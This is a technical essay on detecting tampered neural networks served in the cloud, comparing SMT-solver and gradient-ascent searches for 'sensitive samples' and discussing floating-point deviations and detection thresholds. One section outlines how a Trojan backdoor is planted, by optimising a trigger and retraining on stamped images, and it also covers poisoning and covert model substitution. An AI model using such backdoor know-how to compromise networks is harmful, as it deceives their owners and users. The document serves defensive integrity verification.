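# Finding inputs that reveal a tampered neural network: SMT solvers compared with gradient search

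## The problem: checking a network that someone else runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs into useful outputs, such as a photograph of a road sign into the sign's name. Companies often train a network themselves and then pay a cloud provider to store it and answer queries with it. The owner then cannot see which weights the provider uses, and someone may have changed them. The owner can still check for changes by sending inputs and looking at the outputs, because for some inputs even a small change in the weights noticeably changes the output.

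*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed such inputs, called them "sensitive samples", and found them by gradient ascent, a numerical search that improves an input step by step. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) looked for them with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula.

### Who knows what

The owner keeps the training data and a trusted copy of the trained network, called the reference network N. The provider runs the served network N', which should be identical to N, and can read and rewrite all of its weights. The owner can access N' only as any paying user does, by sending inputs and receiving results. Docena and colleagues assume that each result gives a probability for every class, while He and colleagues also consider interfaces that return only the few most likely labels, or only the top one.

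He and colleagues list attackers other than the provider who could alter the network on its way to the cloud or in storage. But the provider has a motive too, since a smaller or cruder network costs less to run, and a dishonest provider makes the usual integrity check useless. That check uses a hash, a short string computed from a file that in practice changes if any part of the file does. The owner could compare the hash of N with the hash of the file in the cloud, but the provider reports the second hash. A provider can keep the original file, hash it whenever the owner asks, and even send the whole file back, while using something else to answer queries. The hash would be correct, but it would not show which network produced the answers. Commercial safeguards do not solve this problem. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) reviewed protections offered by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, such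 as model signing and container verification, and concluded that these mainly cover the period before deployment.

The suspicion is plausible. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, treat quietly compressed or retrained language models as a standing risk, and the audit in *KBF* (2026) found 7 of 28 reseller endpoints statistically inconsistent with the models they were supposed to offer. He and colleagues, however, designed sensitive inputs for classifiers, which are easier to check because they return the same answer to the same input, apart from small numerical differences. A language model usually draws its words at random, so, as Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *RESF*, a changed answer does not by itself show that the network has changed, and the test must be statistical.

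*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a language-model provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute, a trick that would also work with classifiers. If the provider diverts a randomly chosen tenth of requests, five test queries will all reach the intact network with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Such a test therefore checks only the network that answered it, and the owner has to repeat it to learn about the rest of the traffic.

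### What the network computes

The networks in question consist of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs a₁, …, aₙ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant b, the bias, which people usually count among the weights:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

In the inner, "hidden" layers the neuron then applies an activation function. The common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive value on and replaces a negative one by zero:

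a = max(z, 0)

The output layer leaves out the ReLU. Its z is the logit, the network's final score. For a yes-or-no classification the sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of about 1.386 gives 0.8. With more than two classes, the network outputs one logit per class, and a related function, softmax, converts them together into probabilities.

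A changed weight can leave a network's output the same for some inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1, a single hidden neuron h = max(x − y, 0), and the logit 4h − 1, and someone raises the weight 4 to 5. For x = 0.2 and y = 0.7, the hidden neuron outputs 0, so the change has no effect and both versions give the logit −1 and the probability 0.27. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.8, so the change raises the logit from 2.2 to 3.0 and the probability from 0.90 to 0.95.

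### What an attacker changes

Docena and colleagues built their case study around the Trojan attack, which He and colleagues also tested. A network with a Trojan behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants. He and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises faces correctly but labels anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses "A. J. Buckley", which would get a stranger past a face-controlled door.

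In the version Docena and colleagues outline, the attacker first picks some well-connected neurons partway through the network and adjusts the trigger until it produces high values in them. The attacker then stamps the trigger on training images of every class, gives them all the desired label, and retrains the network on these and unstamped images. Retraining links the trigger to the false label, while the unstamped images help preserve the network's ordinary answers when the trigger is absent. An attacker without the training data can reconstruct substitutes from the network.

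He and colleagues also studied two modifications that need no trigger:

- Targeted poisoning retrains the network on malicious examples so that it gets one class wrong. In their test a network for traffic signs misread the stop sign, either as any other sign or specifically as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and the attack was meant to leave the other signs alone.
- Compression stores the weights more crudely to save money. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 cut the storage to a quarter, and the accuracy of their image classifier fell only from 87.59 to 86.94 per cent.

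Both attackers and cost-cutters thus have reason to preserve the network's answers to ordinary inputs, which are the ones an owner would naturally send. An owner does not know a Trojan's trigger, so cannot include it in a test. Poisoning is somewhat easier to detect. An owner who guessed that the attack had hit a whole class could send one picture of each sign, since that dataset has only about forty kinds. This would not help if the attack targeted a narrower group of images.

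Ordinary images can eventually reveal tampering, at least for the modifications tested by He, Zhang and Lee. The 2019 version of their *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* reports how many ordinary images were needed for at least one to get a different label in 99 trials out of 100. The face network with a Trojan took 21 images, and the compressed network took 126. If the images count as independent draws, about one in five exposed the Trojan and about one in twenty-eight exposed the compression. But providers charge by the query, and more images would be needed if an attacker preserved the ordinary answers more carefully.

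### Inputs that react to the weights

A sensitive input is one chosen so that N and a modified N' give clearly different outputs. In the toy network, x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 is sensitive to the change from 4 to 5, and x = 0.2 and y = 0.7 is not. The owner prepares a few such inputs on the trusted copy and stores them with N's correct outputs. He and colleagues call this small set a fingerprint. Checking the provider then means sending the stored inputs and comparing what comes back. (Paul and Zuzak describe the method as needing a view of the values that enter the last layer, but the comparison uses only what any user receives.)

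Which inputs are useful depends on what the provider returns. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, both versions of the toy network favour the same class, so an owner who sees only the label would not notice the tampering. At x = 0.52 and y = 0.30, the probability moves by about as much, from 0.47 to 0.52, but the label flips because the input lies close to the boundary between the classes. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build fingerprints for label-only access, placing the inputs near steep parts of the boundary.

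Sensitive inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are better known. An adversarial example is also a natural input with slight alterations, but an attacker makes the alterations so that an unchanged network gives a wrong answer. Write f(W, x) for the output of a network with weights W on input x. For an adversarial example the input changes by some small Δx and the weights stay fixed:

f(W, x + Δx) ≠ f(W, x)

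For a sensitive input the weights change by δ and the input stays fixed:

f(W + δ, x) ≠ f(W, x)

It does not matter whether N classifies the sensitive input correctly. The owner only needs to know what N's answer was.

The alterations have to be slight because a provider who recognises a test can treat it differently from other traffic, most simply by passing it to an untouched copy of N. Both groups therefore start from a natural image and keep the result close to it.

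### Two ways to search

Gradient ascent needs a score for every possible input. He et al. score an input by how strongly N's outputs react to small changes in the weights. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, meaning which pixels to brighten or darken and in what proportion. The search starts at a natural image, takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. If a step takes a pixel outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, the program sets it to the nearest permitted value. This correction is called projection, and the procedure is called projected gradient ascent. It stops after a fixed number of steps or when the image has drifted too far from the original.

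Gradient ascent is fast, but its result can depend on the starting point. In the toy network, when the output weight is under suspicion, the reaction is the size of h. Starting from x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, the search raises x and lowers y until it reaches the corner x = 1, y = 0. Starting from x = 0.2 and y = 0.7, it doesn't move, because h is zero there and at every nearby point, so no small step increases the reaction.

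An SMT solver works from a description of the wanted input. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. "Satisfiability" is the question whether any values make a formula true, and the "theory" fixes what the symbols in the formula mean, which for these networks is arithmetic on real numbers. Suppose the owner of the toy network wants an input for which the change from 4 to 5 moves the logit by at least 0.5. The logit moves by exactly h, so the formula is

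0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and max(x − y, 0) ≥ 0.5

This formula is satisfiable. The solver returns "sat" and can supply values that make it true, perhaps x = 0.9 and y = 0.1. It has no duty to find the best pair, only one that meets the conditions. If the owner asks for a movement of 1.5, the formula becomes

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and max(x − y, 0) ≥ 1.5

and the answer is "unsat", because x − y can never exceed 1. There are infinitely many pairs x and y, and "unsat" rules out all of them at once. A gradient search that failed to reach 1.5 would leave open whether a better starting point might have succeeded.

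The third possible answer is "unknown". In SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for these solvers, it means that the search was inconclusive. The solver may have run out of time or memory, or, as cvc5's documentation page *SMT Solver Outputs* explains, its procedure may be unable to settle every problem of the kind it was given. "Unknown" is therefore not evidence that no sensitive input exists. This matters in practice because Docena and colleagues found the solver far slower than gradient ascent and had to work hard to get answers even for very small networks.

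Both search methods are derived for two networks with the same architecture, meaning the same layers and neurons, connected in the same way. Docena and colleagues say explicitly that their attacker changes weights and biases but does not add layers or neurons. He and colleagues write that their method makes no assumptions about architecture, and an owner can apply it to many kinds of network, but their formulas keep the function f fixed and change only its weights. This covers storing weights in 8 bits and pruning, which sets some weights to zero, but not replacing the network with a different, smaller one. He and colleagues mention that kind of fraud among their motives, though the only compression they tested was reduced precision. A sensitive input might well expose the swap, since two separately built networks seldom agree to several decimal places, but neither derivation gives the owner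 a reason to count on it.

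## Deciding how large a difference counts as tampering

The owner has to choose the smallest change that counts before running an SMT solver, such as the 0.5 change in the toy network's logit. With gradient ascent, the owner can measure the change afterwards. Docena and colleagues therefore fix a detection threshold, β̄, before they search. They attribute a difference of at least β̄ between the probabilities from N and N' to an attack and treat any smaller difference as harmless.

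An owner who searches by gradient ascent still needs a threshold later, to decide whether a difference in the sixth decimal place between the provider's answer and the stored one counts as tampering. A low threshold can cause false alarms, but a high one lets weak tampering pass and makes suitable inputs harder to find. The two groups disagree about how much the output of an untouched network varies, which limits how low the threshold can be.

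### The dispute over zero false positives

He and colleagues promise "guaranteed zero false positives", meaning that their test never raises an alarm about an intact network. They reason that the same weights and input always give the same output, so any difference proves that the weights have changed. They report no false alarms on any network they tried. But they tested on only one server, with one graphics processor (GPU) and one version of the software, so they could not have observed differences between machines.

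Docena and colleagues reply that the guarantee is "not quite true", because arithmetic differs slightly between platforms. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, give an example in which two Intel processors label an image "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, while an AMD processor gives 0.98742346. The results differ because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. On an imaginary machine that keeps one significant digit, 7 + 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Computing 4 − 5 first gives 7 − 1 = 6. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and different processors split such sums differently.

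Schlögl and colleagues ran the same networks on 75 types of machine and got up to 26 different sets of probabilities for one network and one input. Each CPU gave the same results on every run, but on GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same device. The GPU software times several ways of computing a layer just before first running it and keeps the fastest, so a temporary load on the machine can change which method it uses and therefore how the results are rounded.

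Tighter control can make a network's results deterministic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical internal values over ten repeats of a language model on each GPU, and between GPUs of the same generation, but not across generations. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) accept a test for exact equality if the hardware and software stay fixed and the results do not depend on which other queries the machine is processing, but a cloud customer usually controls none of these conditions.

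In their main tests, He and colleagues compared only the top label, which hides nearly all of these differences. The exceptions are inputs at the boundary between two classes, and label-only tests use inputs near that boundary on purpose. In another example from Schlögl and colleagues, the Intel processors give "shirt" a confidence of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gives the label "coat". Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested the 200 images out of 2,000 on which a classifier's two leading classes were closest, and none changed its label in 27 careful conversions to other software. However, a search can place an input much closer to the boundary than any of those images. False alarms from label comparisons are therefore rare, but He and colleagues cannot rule them out. The owner can reduce the risk further by rejecting inputs within rounding distance of the boundary.

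### How large benign deviations are

Docena and colleagues set the threshold β̄ at 0.01, one percentage point of probability. To see whether harmless differences could reach it, they compared networks with weights in float16, which has about three significant digits, with versions in the usual float32, which has about seven. Across seven sensitive inputs, the probability changed by at most 0.00004, a 250th of the threshold. The simulated Trojans changed it by at least 0.0249.

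This check is a proxy for a change of hardware. It is harsher in one respect, because converting a weight to float16 can shift it by one part in about 2,000, whereas a single float32 operation errs by at most one part in about 17 million. But the networks had at most 121 neurons, and running a large network involves far more rounding.

Recent measurements on larger networks support a threshold of 0.01 as long as the provider computes in float32. Rane ran four image classifiers and a text classifier in several inference programs and compared their answers on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. No label changed with a larger batch (the number of inputs processed together), a move from CPU to GPU, or any of 34 strict float32 conversions. The largest difference in any logit across those conversions was 0.0045. Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, such a difference can change a probability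 by at most about 0.0011. With softmax, the limit is about twice that, because two logits can move in opposite directions. The threshold is therefore at least four times the largest change in probability that these differences could cause.

Other studies found similar results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four GPU types in float32 and found typical differences of a millionth to a hundred-thousandth after each operation, with no steady growth through the layers. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) ran one image classifier on pairs of devices, which ranged from small ARM boards to an Intel desktop processor. In float32, both devices in every pair gave the same labels for all 1,000 images.

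Typical differences can mislead because the largest may be far greater. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compared a speech network's scores on CPU and GPU. The median difference was 0.0000014 and 95 per cent were below 0.000003, but the largest was 1.19. Neurons in a spiking network either fire or stay silent, so a tiny rounding error can make one fire, which probably explains the outlier; a ReLU's output has no such jump. Faulty software can also cause large deviations without any attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 87,840 models on several makes of hardware and found that outputs departed from the baseline for 0.2 per cent of models on AMD and 0.4 per cent on Intel, in some cases apparently because an operation was implemented wrongly.

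A computation listed as "float32" on an invoice may also have run at lower precision. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), recent Nvidia GPUs typically perform float32 multiplications in the TF32 format, which rounds the inputs to roughly float16's precision, unless someone switches it off. When Rane left TF32 on in one of the programs, between one and nine labels changed per image classifier.

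A threshold of 0.01 no longer looks safe when the network is deliberately run in 16-bit arithmetic. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran language models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer digits than float16, one word had a probability of 49.75 per cent in one run and 46.64 in another, a gap three times the threshold. In float32 the variation almost vanished. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. After allowing for the effect of recompiling the program, moving the main part of the network from bfloat16 to float32 cut the rate at which a change of platform altered the top-ranked prediction from 13.3 percentage points to 0.3. Small classifiers may deviate less than these models, but an owner who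 permits 16-bit computation should measure the deviation before relying on 0.01.

### When lower precision is a breach

The two groups disagree about whether reduced precision counts as tampering. Docena et al. use the difference between float16 and float32 as their example of a harmless change. He et al. count low precision as an attack, because the customer pays for more computing resources than the provider uses.

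Audits of language models often take the second view. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists 8-bit and 4-bit versions among the substitutions a dishonest provider might make, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) counts serving a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit reference as cheating. *API-TAIL* cautions that honest providers also choose their own inference software and settings, usually without documenting them, and that an audit against a single reference set-up confuses those choices with fraud.

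How large a difference counts as tampering depends on what the provider agreed to do, so no measurement can settle it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore include the number format in the specification, alongside the weights. An owner whose contract requires float32 can treat a drop to 8 bits as a breach and keep the threshold low. If the contract allows float16, the differences it causes count as benign.

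Allowing the provider to use 8 bits creates a harder problem, which a higher threshold does not solve well. Rane found that 8-bit conversions that preserved an image classifier's accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of its labels. Two versions of one classifier, made with the same conversion recipe but different sets of 256 sample images to fix the number ranges, disagreed on 3.4 per cent of labels. It is better for the owner to make the 8-bit version, use it as the reference network N, and require the provider to run that file. The stored answers should then come from hardware like the provider's. Shin ran an identical 8-bit file on different devices and found that 35 to 42 labels in 1,000 changed whenever the devices used different routines for integer arithmetic, and none changed when they used the same one.

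### Setting the threshold

The owner can calibrate β̄ by running N on every set-up the contract permits and recording how far the outputs spread. Karvonen and colleagues pool such runs and flag only results outside the pooled range. Yao and colleagues set their limits at three times the largest differences they saw on 50 inputs per model, and then had no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. Their limits apply to each operation inside the network, which a customer cannot see, but the same method works for final outputs.

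Tolerating more set-ups makes the test weaker. For one language model, Karvonen and colleagues found that allowing two GPU types made a small change in the sampling settings harder to detect. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) uses the term "detection floor" for the least tampering that can be distinguished from differences that occur without tampering. In its tests on compressed language models, the floor depended on which two computing environments the check compared.

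Calibration should include sensitive inputs. A rounding error in a product has the same effect as a slightly different weight, so an input that reacts strongly to the weights may also react strongly to rounding. Rane and Shin measured ordinary inputs, which could understate the deviation that rounding causes on sensitive ones. The solver needs β̄ before any sensitive input has been found, so the owner has to start with a provisional value, run the search, and measure the benign deviation on the inputs it finds. The owner then discards any input whose benign deviation comes close to β̄.

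If the provider rounds the probabilities it reports, β̄ must be larger than one step of the reported scale. With two decimals, for example, a true probability near 0.125 can appear as 0.12 on one machine and 0.13 on another, and a smaller β̄ would cause that difference of 0.01 to be flagged as tampering.

### From a probability to a logit

The solver works with logits, because the sigmoid contains an exponential that would complicate the formula. The owner therefore has to translate β̄ into a logit threshold, ε̄, the smallest change in the logit that the solver must achieve. Docena and colleagues do this at the image from which their search starts, a speed-limit sign. Their network outputs the probability that a sign is a stop sign, and N gives this image a logit of −4.851. They try a rise of 1:

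σ(−4.851) ≈ 0.0078

σ(−3.851) ≈ 0.0208

The probability moves by 0.0131, which exceeds 0.01, so they set ε̄ = 1.

That calculation holds for the start image, but the solver returns an altered one, whose logit may be different. Docena and colleagues require the altered image to keep its speed-limit label, which only keeps the logit below 0. The sigmoid flattens out at very negative logits, so the same rise can have almost no effect on the probability there. Their paper does not work through this case, but the figures follow directly from the formula for σ:

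| Original logit | Change in probability if the logit rises by 1 | Rise needed to change the probability by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2311 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 0.1497 | 0.09 |
| −4.851 | 0.0131 | 0.84 |
| −6.5 | 0.0026 | 2.05 |
| −8 | 0.0006 | 3.44 |

At −8, the solver would correctly answer "sat" and give the owner an input whose predicted effect is one seventeenth of the detection threshold. The provider could make exactly the change the owner feared and still pass. The inputs that Docena and colleagues found did not have this problem, since each changed the attacked network's probability by more than 0.01, but their query did not guarantee this.

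A lower bound on the original logit repairs the query. Writing z for that logit, the owner needs

σ(z + 1) − σ(z) ≥ 0.01

which holds when z lies between about −5.12 and 4.12. The speed-limit label already takes care of the upper end, so the owner only has to add the condition z ≥ −5.1, rounded up slightly for safety. The start image sits just 0.27 above the exact limit, so even a modest alteration could cross it.

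The bound also excludes useful inputs whose logit is lower but would rise by much more than 1. If the solver finds nothing, the owner can move down the table and ask for an input with z ≥ −6.5 and a rise of at least 2.05.

With more than two classes, the probability of the target class depends on the other logits too. Suppose there are K classes and the weight change affects only the target's logit, z_t. Softmax then gives the target the probability σ(m), where

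m = z_t − log(sum of e^(z_j) over the other classes j)

and m takes the place of z in the bound. The logarithm and exponentials would again burden the solver, but the logarithm can never exceed the largest of the other logits plus log(K − 1). It is therefore enough to require, for every other class j,

z_t ≥ z_j − 5.12 + log(K − 1)

For forty kinds of traffic sign, this means the target's logit can be at most about 1.46 below the highest logit. The upper limit is again met automatically as long as another class has a higher logit than the target.

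## The gradient search

An output counts as evidence of tampering only if it moves by at least a set threshold. The owner needs inputs whose outputs move that far when someone alters the weights, and uses gradient ascent to search for the largest movement it can reach. This requires scoring inputs against a weight change that nobody has seen yet.

### A score for an unknown change

Suppose N has r outputs, f₁ to f_r. The owner selects the watched weights W, the subset assumed to change, and tampering adds an unknown δ to them. He and colleagues begin with the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, summed over all outputs:

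D(x) = Σᵢ (fᵢ(W + δ, x) − fᵢ(W, x))²

The best test input is the x that makes D largest, but nobody can compute D without δ. They therefore use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats each output as a straight-line function of the weights close to their present values:

fᵢ(W + δ, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ(x) · δ

Here gᵢ(x) lists the derivatives of output i with respect to the watched weights. The dot means that each derivative is multiplied by the change in its weight and the products are added up. Substituting this into D gives

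D(x) ≈ Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) · δ)²

The owner can calculate every gᵢ(x) from N alone. The last step drops δ and keeps only the squared lengths of the lists:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(x)‖²

If the lists form the rows of a matrix, S is the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of its entries. In the toy network with the logit 4h − 1, suppose the owner watches the weight 4 and the bias −1. The derivatives of the logit with respect to these are h and 1, so S = h² + 1, and the search looks for an input that makes h large.

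### What the score loses without a direction

He and colleagues justify the last step by calling (gᵢ · δ)² proportional to ‖gᵢ‖². The exact relation has another factor:

(gᵢ · δ)² = ‖gᵢ‖² ‖δ‖² cos²θ

θ is the angle between gᵢ and δ, and it varies from input to input. An input can therefore have a high score and still miss the tampering completely. Suppose two neurons feed a logit, and an attacker raises the first neuron's weight by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1. An input that makes both neurons output 3 has a squared length of 18, but the logit moves by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. An input that makes them output 2 and 0 has a squared length of only 4, and the logit moves by 0.2. The search would prefer the useless input.

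S still limits the effect of tampering, since to first order the outputs cannot move by more than √S times the length of δ. It also ranks inputs correctly on average if δ is equally likely to point in any direction. Trojans do not meet that condition. Docena and colleagues model them as raising some of the weights into the output layer and lowering others to compensate, which is the pattern that produces cancellation. An owner who has a particular δ in mind can avoid the problem by applying gradient ascent to D itself.

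The Taylor expansion also leaves out terms that grow with the square of δ, so S describes small changes better than large ones.

### When the owner watches only the last layer

In their main experiments, He and colleagues watch the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that all existing attacks modify it and that the output reacts to it most strongly. They leave the score in its general form, but for logits it becomes much simpler. If A stands for the last hidden activations, logit i is

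zᵢ = wᵢ · A + bᵢ

Its derivative with respect to each weight in wᵢ is the activation which that weight multiplies. The derivative with respect to bᵢ is 1, and the weights of the other logits have no effect on zᵢ. Each squared length is therefore ‖A‖² + 1, and

S(x) = r‖A(x)‖² + r

Since r is the same for every input, the search in effect maximizes the activity of the last hidden layer. The Taylor expansion is exact here because a logit is linear in the last layer's weights. If only these weights change, the logit changes by δ · A, however large δ is. Docena and colleagues base their solver condition on the same identity.

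Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive a similar target in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*. They start from the same expansion, observe that the derivatives in each layer grow with the activations, and maximise the absolute values of the logits instead of any derivative. Since the weights of N are fixed, very large logits require large activations. But large activations do not guarantee large logits, because positive and negative weights can cancel and leave a logit near zero even when ‖A‖ is large. For an owner who watches the last layer, ‖A‖² is the more accurate target and just as easy to compute.

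Probabilities add another factor. In *VerIDeep*, He and colleagues define the network's output as softmax probabilities. For a yes-or-no network that returns the probability p, the corresponding score is

S(x) = p²(1 − p)² (‖A(x)‖² + 1)

The factor in front is about 640 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. A search on probabilities therefore moves the input towards the boundary between the classes as well as towards large activations. Being near the boundary is useful to an owner who sees only labels. A search on logits does not favour the boundary and can end on the flat part of the sigmoid.

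### How the search moves

The search starts from a natural image, v₀, and climbs in small steps, projecting the image onto the pixel range after each one. He and colleagues stop it after 1,000 steps, or sooner if the image has moved too far from v₀. They use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.001. According to *VerIDeep*, a limit on relative distance (the distance from v₀ divided by the length of v₀) generally works better.

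To show the trade-off, He and colleagues removed the distance limit and ran a search on the face network for 50,000 steps. The sensitivity rose substantially before levelling off, but artefacts appeared in the image. An input from a 1,000-step run may therefore have a sensitivity well below the maximum, but it can still reveal tampering if its output changes by more than the detection threshold.

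The formal problem includes the distance limit as a constraint, but the printed algorithm projects only onto the pixel range and stops when the image crosses the distance limit. The program checks the distance before each step, so it returns the first image beyond the limit, which exceeds it by at most one small step. By stopping there, the search also misses any improvement it could have made by changing the image further while keeping it at the permitted distance.

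Both are easy to repair. The program can first set the pixels to permitted values. If the image is then too far from v₀, the program can move it straight back towards v₀ until it reaches the limit, and then continue. The pixels stay within their range because each one moves towards its value in v₀, which is also permitted.

### Neurons that output zero

An input can score high without testing all the watched weights. If a neuron outputs 0, as in the toy network, changes to the last-layer weights it feeds don't affect the network's output, however large they are. With ReLU, small changes to the weights leading into the neuron have no effect either, because it still outputs 0 until a change is large enough to activate it.

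The score can even favour inputs with this weakness. Activations of 10, 0, 0 and 0 have a squared length of 100, while four activations of 4 have a squared length of 64. The first input scores higher, but it cannot reveal tampering with the weights fed by the three neurons whose activations are 0.

He and colleagues therefore generate many sensitive inputs, 500 in their tests, and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They call this maximum active-neuron cover. The program first picks the input that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the input that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

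This greedy rule can miss the best combination. Suppose there are six neurons and the owner wants two inputs. One candidate activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, another activates 1, 2 and 5, and a third activates 3, 4 and 6. The greedy rule picks the first candidate and ends up covering only five neurons, although the other two together would cover all six. Finding the best set is NP-hard, as He and colleagues note, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The greedy rule always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage and needs only one ordinary run of the network per candidate.

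A more practical weakness is that the rule counts a neuron as covered if its output is above zero. With an activation of 0.001, a weight change of 0.25 moves the logit by only 0.00025. If the owner needs the logit to move by 1 and expects single weights to change by 0.25, the neuron has to output at least 4, so 4 would be a better cut-off than 0. Good coverage may also be unachievable, since Gao and colleagues warn that activating all the neurons becomes difficult in deep networks with more than about ten classes.

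### What a search costs

He and colleagues tested networks as large as VGG-16, a face recogniser with 16 layers. On a server with one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, they needed 3.2 seconds on average to generate each sensitive input. At that rate, a pool of 500 inputs takes about 27 minutes, and the owner has to generate it only once for each version of N.

Later measurements on bigger networks are less encouraging. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, timed the method on an RTX 3090, a newer card. Finding one input for ResNet50, a common image classifier, took 3.7 seconds with images of 32 × 32 pixels and 141 seconds at 224 × 224. For ViT-L-32, which has about 307 million weights, it took 193 seconds. At that rate, a pool of 500 inputs would take almost 27 hours.

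Much of the computation comes from differentiating twice. S already consists of derivatives with respect to the weights, and each step needs the derivative of S with respect to the pixels. The printed algorithm also computes a separate gradient for every output, so each step takes far more computation for a network with 1,000 classes than for one with ten. Hu and colleagues, whose method for language models also differentiates twice, had to generate their test inputs one at a time because standard software averages the first derivatives over a batch of inputs. An owner who watches only the last layer and maximises ‖A‖² avoids the second round of differentiation.

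### Does the search need a convex domain?

Docena and colleagues argue that gradient ascent has demanding preconditions. The set of allowed inputs must be convex, meaning the straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside the set. The search needs a suitable starting point. The owner must also be able to differentiate the score and compute the projection, both of which Docena and colleagues say can be numerically hard.

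For the projection, convexity matters less than whether the program can find the nearest allowed input. This is trivial when each pixel only has to stay within a range. It is also trivial when pixels must be whole numbers, even though that set is not convex because it includes 3 and 4 but not 3.5. The owner can run the search with fractional pixels, round the result at the end, and store N's answer to the rounded image.

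The objection is stronger when a condition depends on the network. In their case study, Docena and colleagues require N to keep labelling the altered image as a speed limit. The images that satisfy this condition can form a complicated region, with no simple formula for finding the nearest one. A gradient search can subtract a penalty from the score whenever the label changes, or it can ignore the condition while searching and then discard the images that break it. Either method may work, but neither guarantees an acceptable input.

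A convex domain does not guarantee the best input either, although Docena and colleagues write as if it did. For that the score would also have to be concave, roughly a single hill with no lower peaks, and neural networks rarely provide such a score. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

a₁ = max(0.4 − x, 0)

a₂ = max(x − 0.4, 0)

Then ‖A‖² = (x − 0.4)². A search that starts at x = 0.3 climbs to x = 0 and stops with a score of 0.16, while x = 1 would score 0.36. The search misses the maximum even though the domain is an interval and the projection is simple.

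The result therefore depends on the starting point, as Docena and colleagues say, but the owner can try many natural images. Their query also depends on a natural image, but the solver covers every allowed alteration of it, while gradient ascent follows a single path.

The differentiability requirement matters more for some watched weights than for others. Software differentiates a ReLU network automatically, and when the owner watches only the last layer and uses logits, the score has corners but no jumps. When the owner watches hidden-layer weights, the score can jump. In the toy network, h = max(x − y, 0), and the logit's derivatives with respect to the two hidden weights are 4x and 4y while the neuron is active and both 0 while it is inactive. At x = y = 0.5, a tiny increase in x makes the score for these two weights jump from 0 to about 8, but the gradient on the inactive side is 0 right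 up to the jump.

A reference network that rounds its internal values to 8 bits causes similar trouble, since rounding produces flat steps. The owner can search on the unrounded version and then check the candidates on the 8-bit one. The owner could also use a search that needs no gradients, such as Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial from the scores of earlier ones. Bai and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Kuttichira and others that applies Bayesian optimisation to the same problem.

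### Later objectives

Several later methods replace the score, either to make the search faster or to suit providers that return only a label. The 2024 method of Bai and colleagues, known as IBSF, looks for inputs at which several classes are nearly tied. The owner picks K classes, by default those that N considers most likely for the starting image, and gradient ascent maximises their partial entropy:

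H(x) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

The sum runs over the K classes, and yᵢ is the probability of class i. Unlike the algorithm of He and colleagues, IBSF returns to the distance limit after each step and continues. One round of differentiation is enough because H contains only outputs. Finding an input took 3.9 seconds instead of 141 for ResNet50 with the larger images, and 8.4 seconds instead of 193 for ViT-L-32.

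IBSF is fast, but the theory behind it is weaker. Bai and colleagues define sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy between the outputs before and after tampering. They assume that tampering changes each probability by zero on average, and find that the sensitivity then equals the entropy of the original output, which is log K for a K-way tie. But the cross-entropy of two identical outputs is that same entropy, so the formula would give an equally high sensitivity if tampering did not change the output at all.

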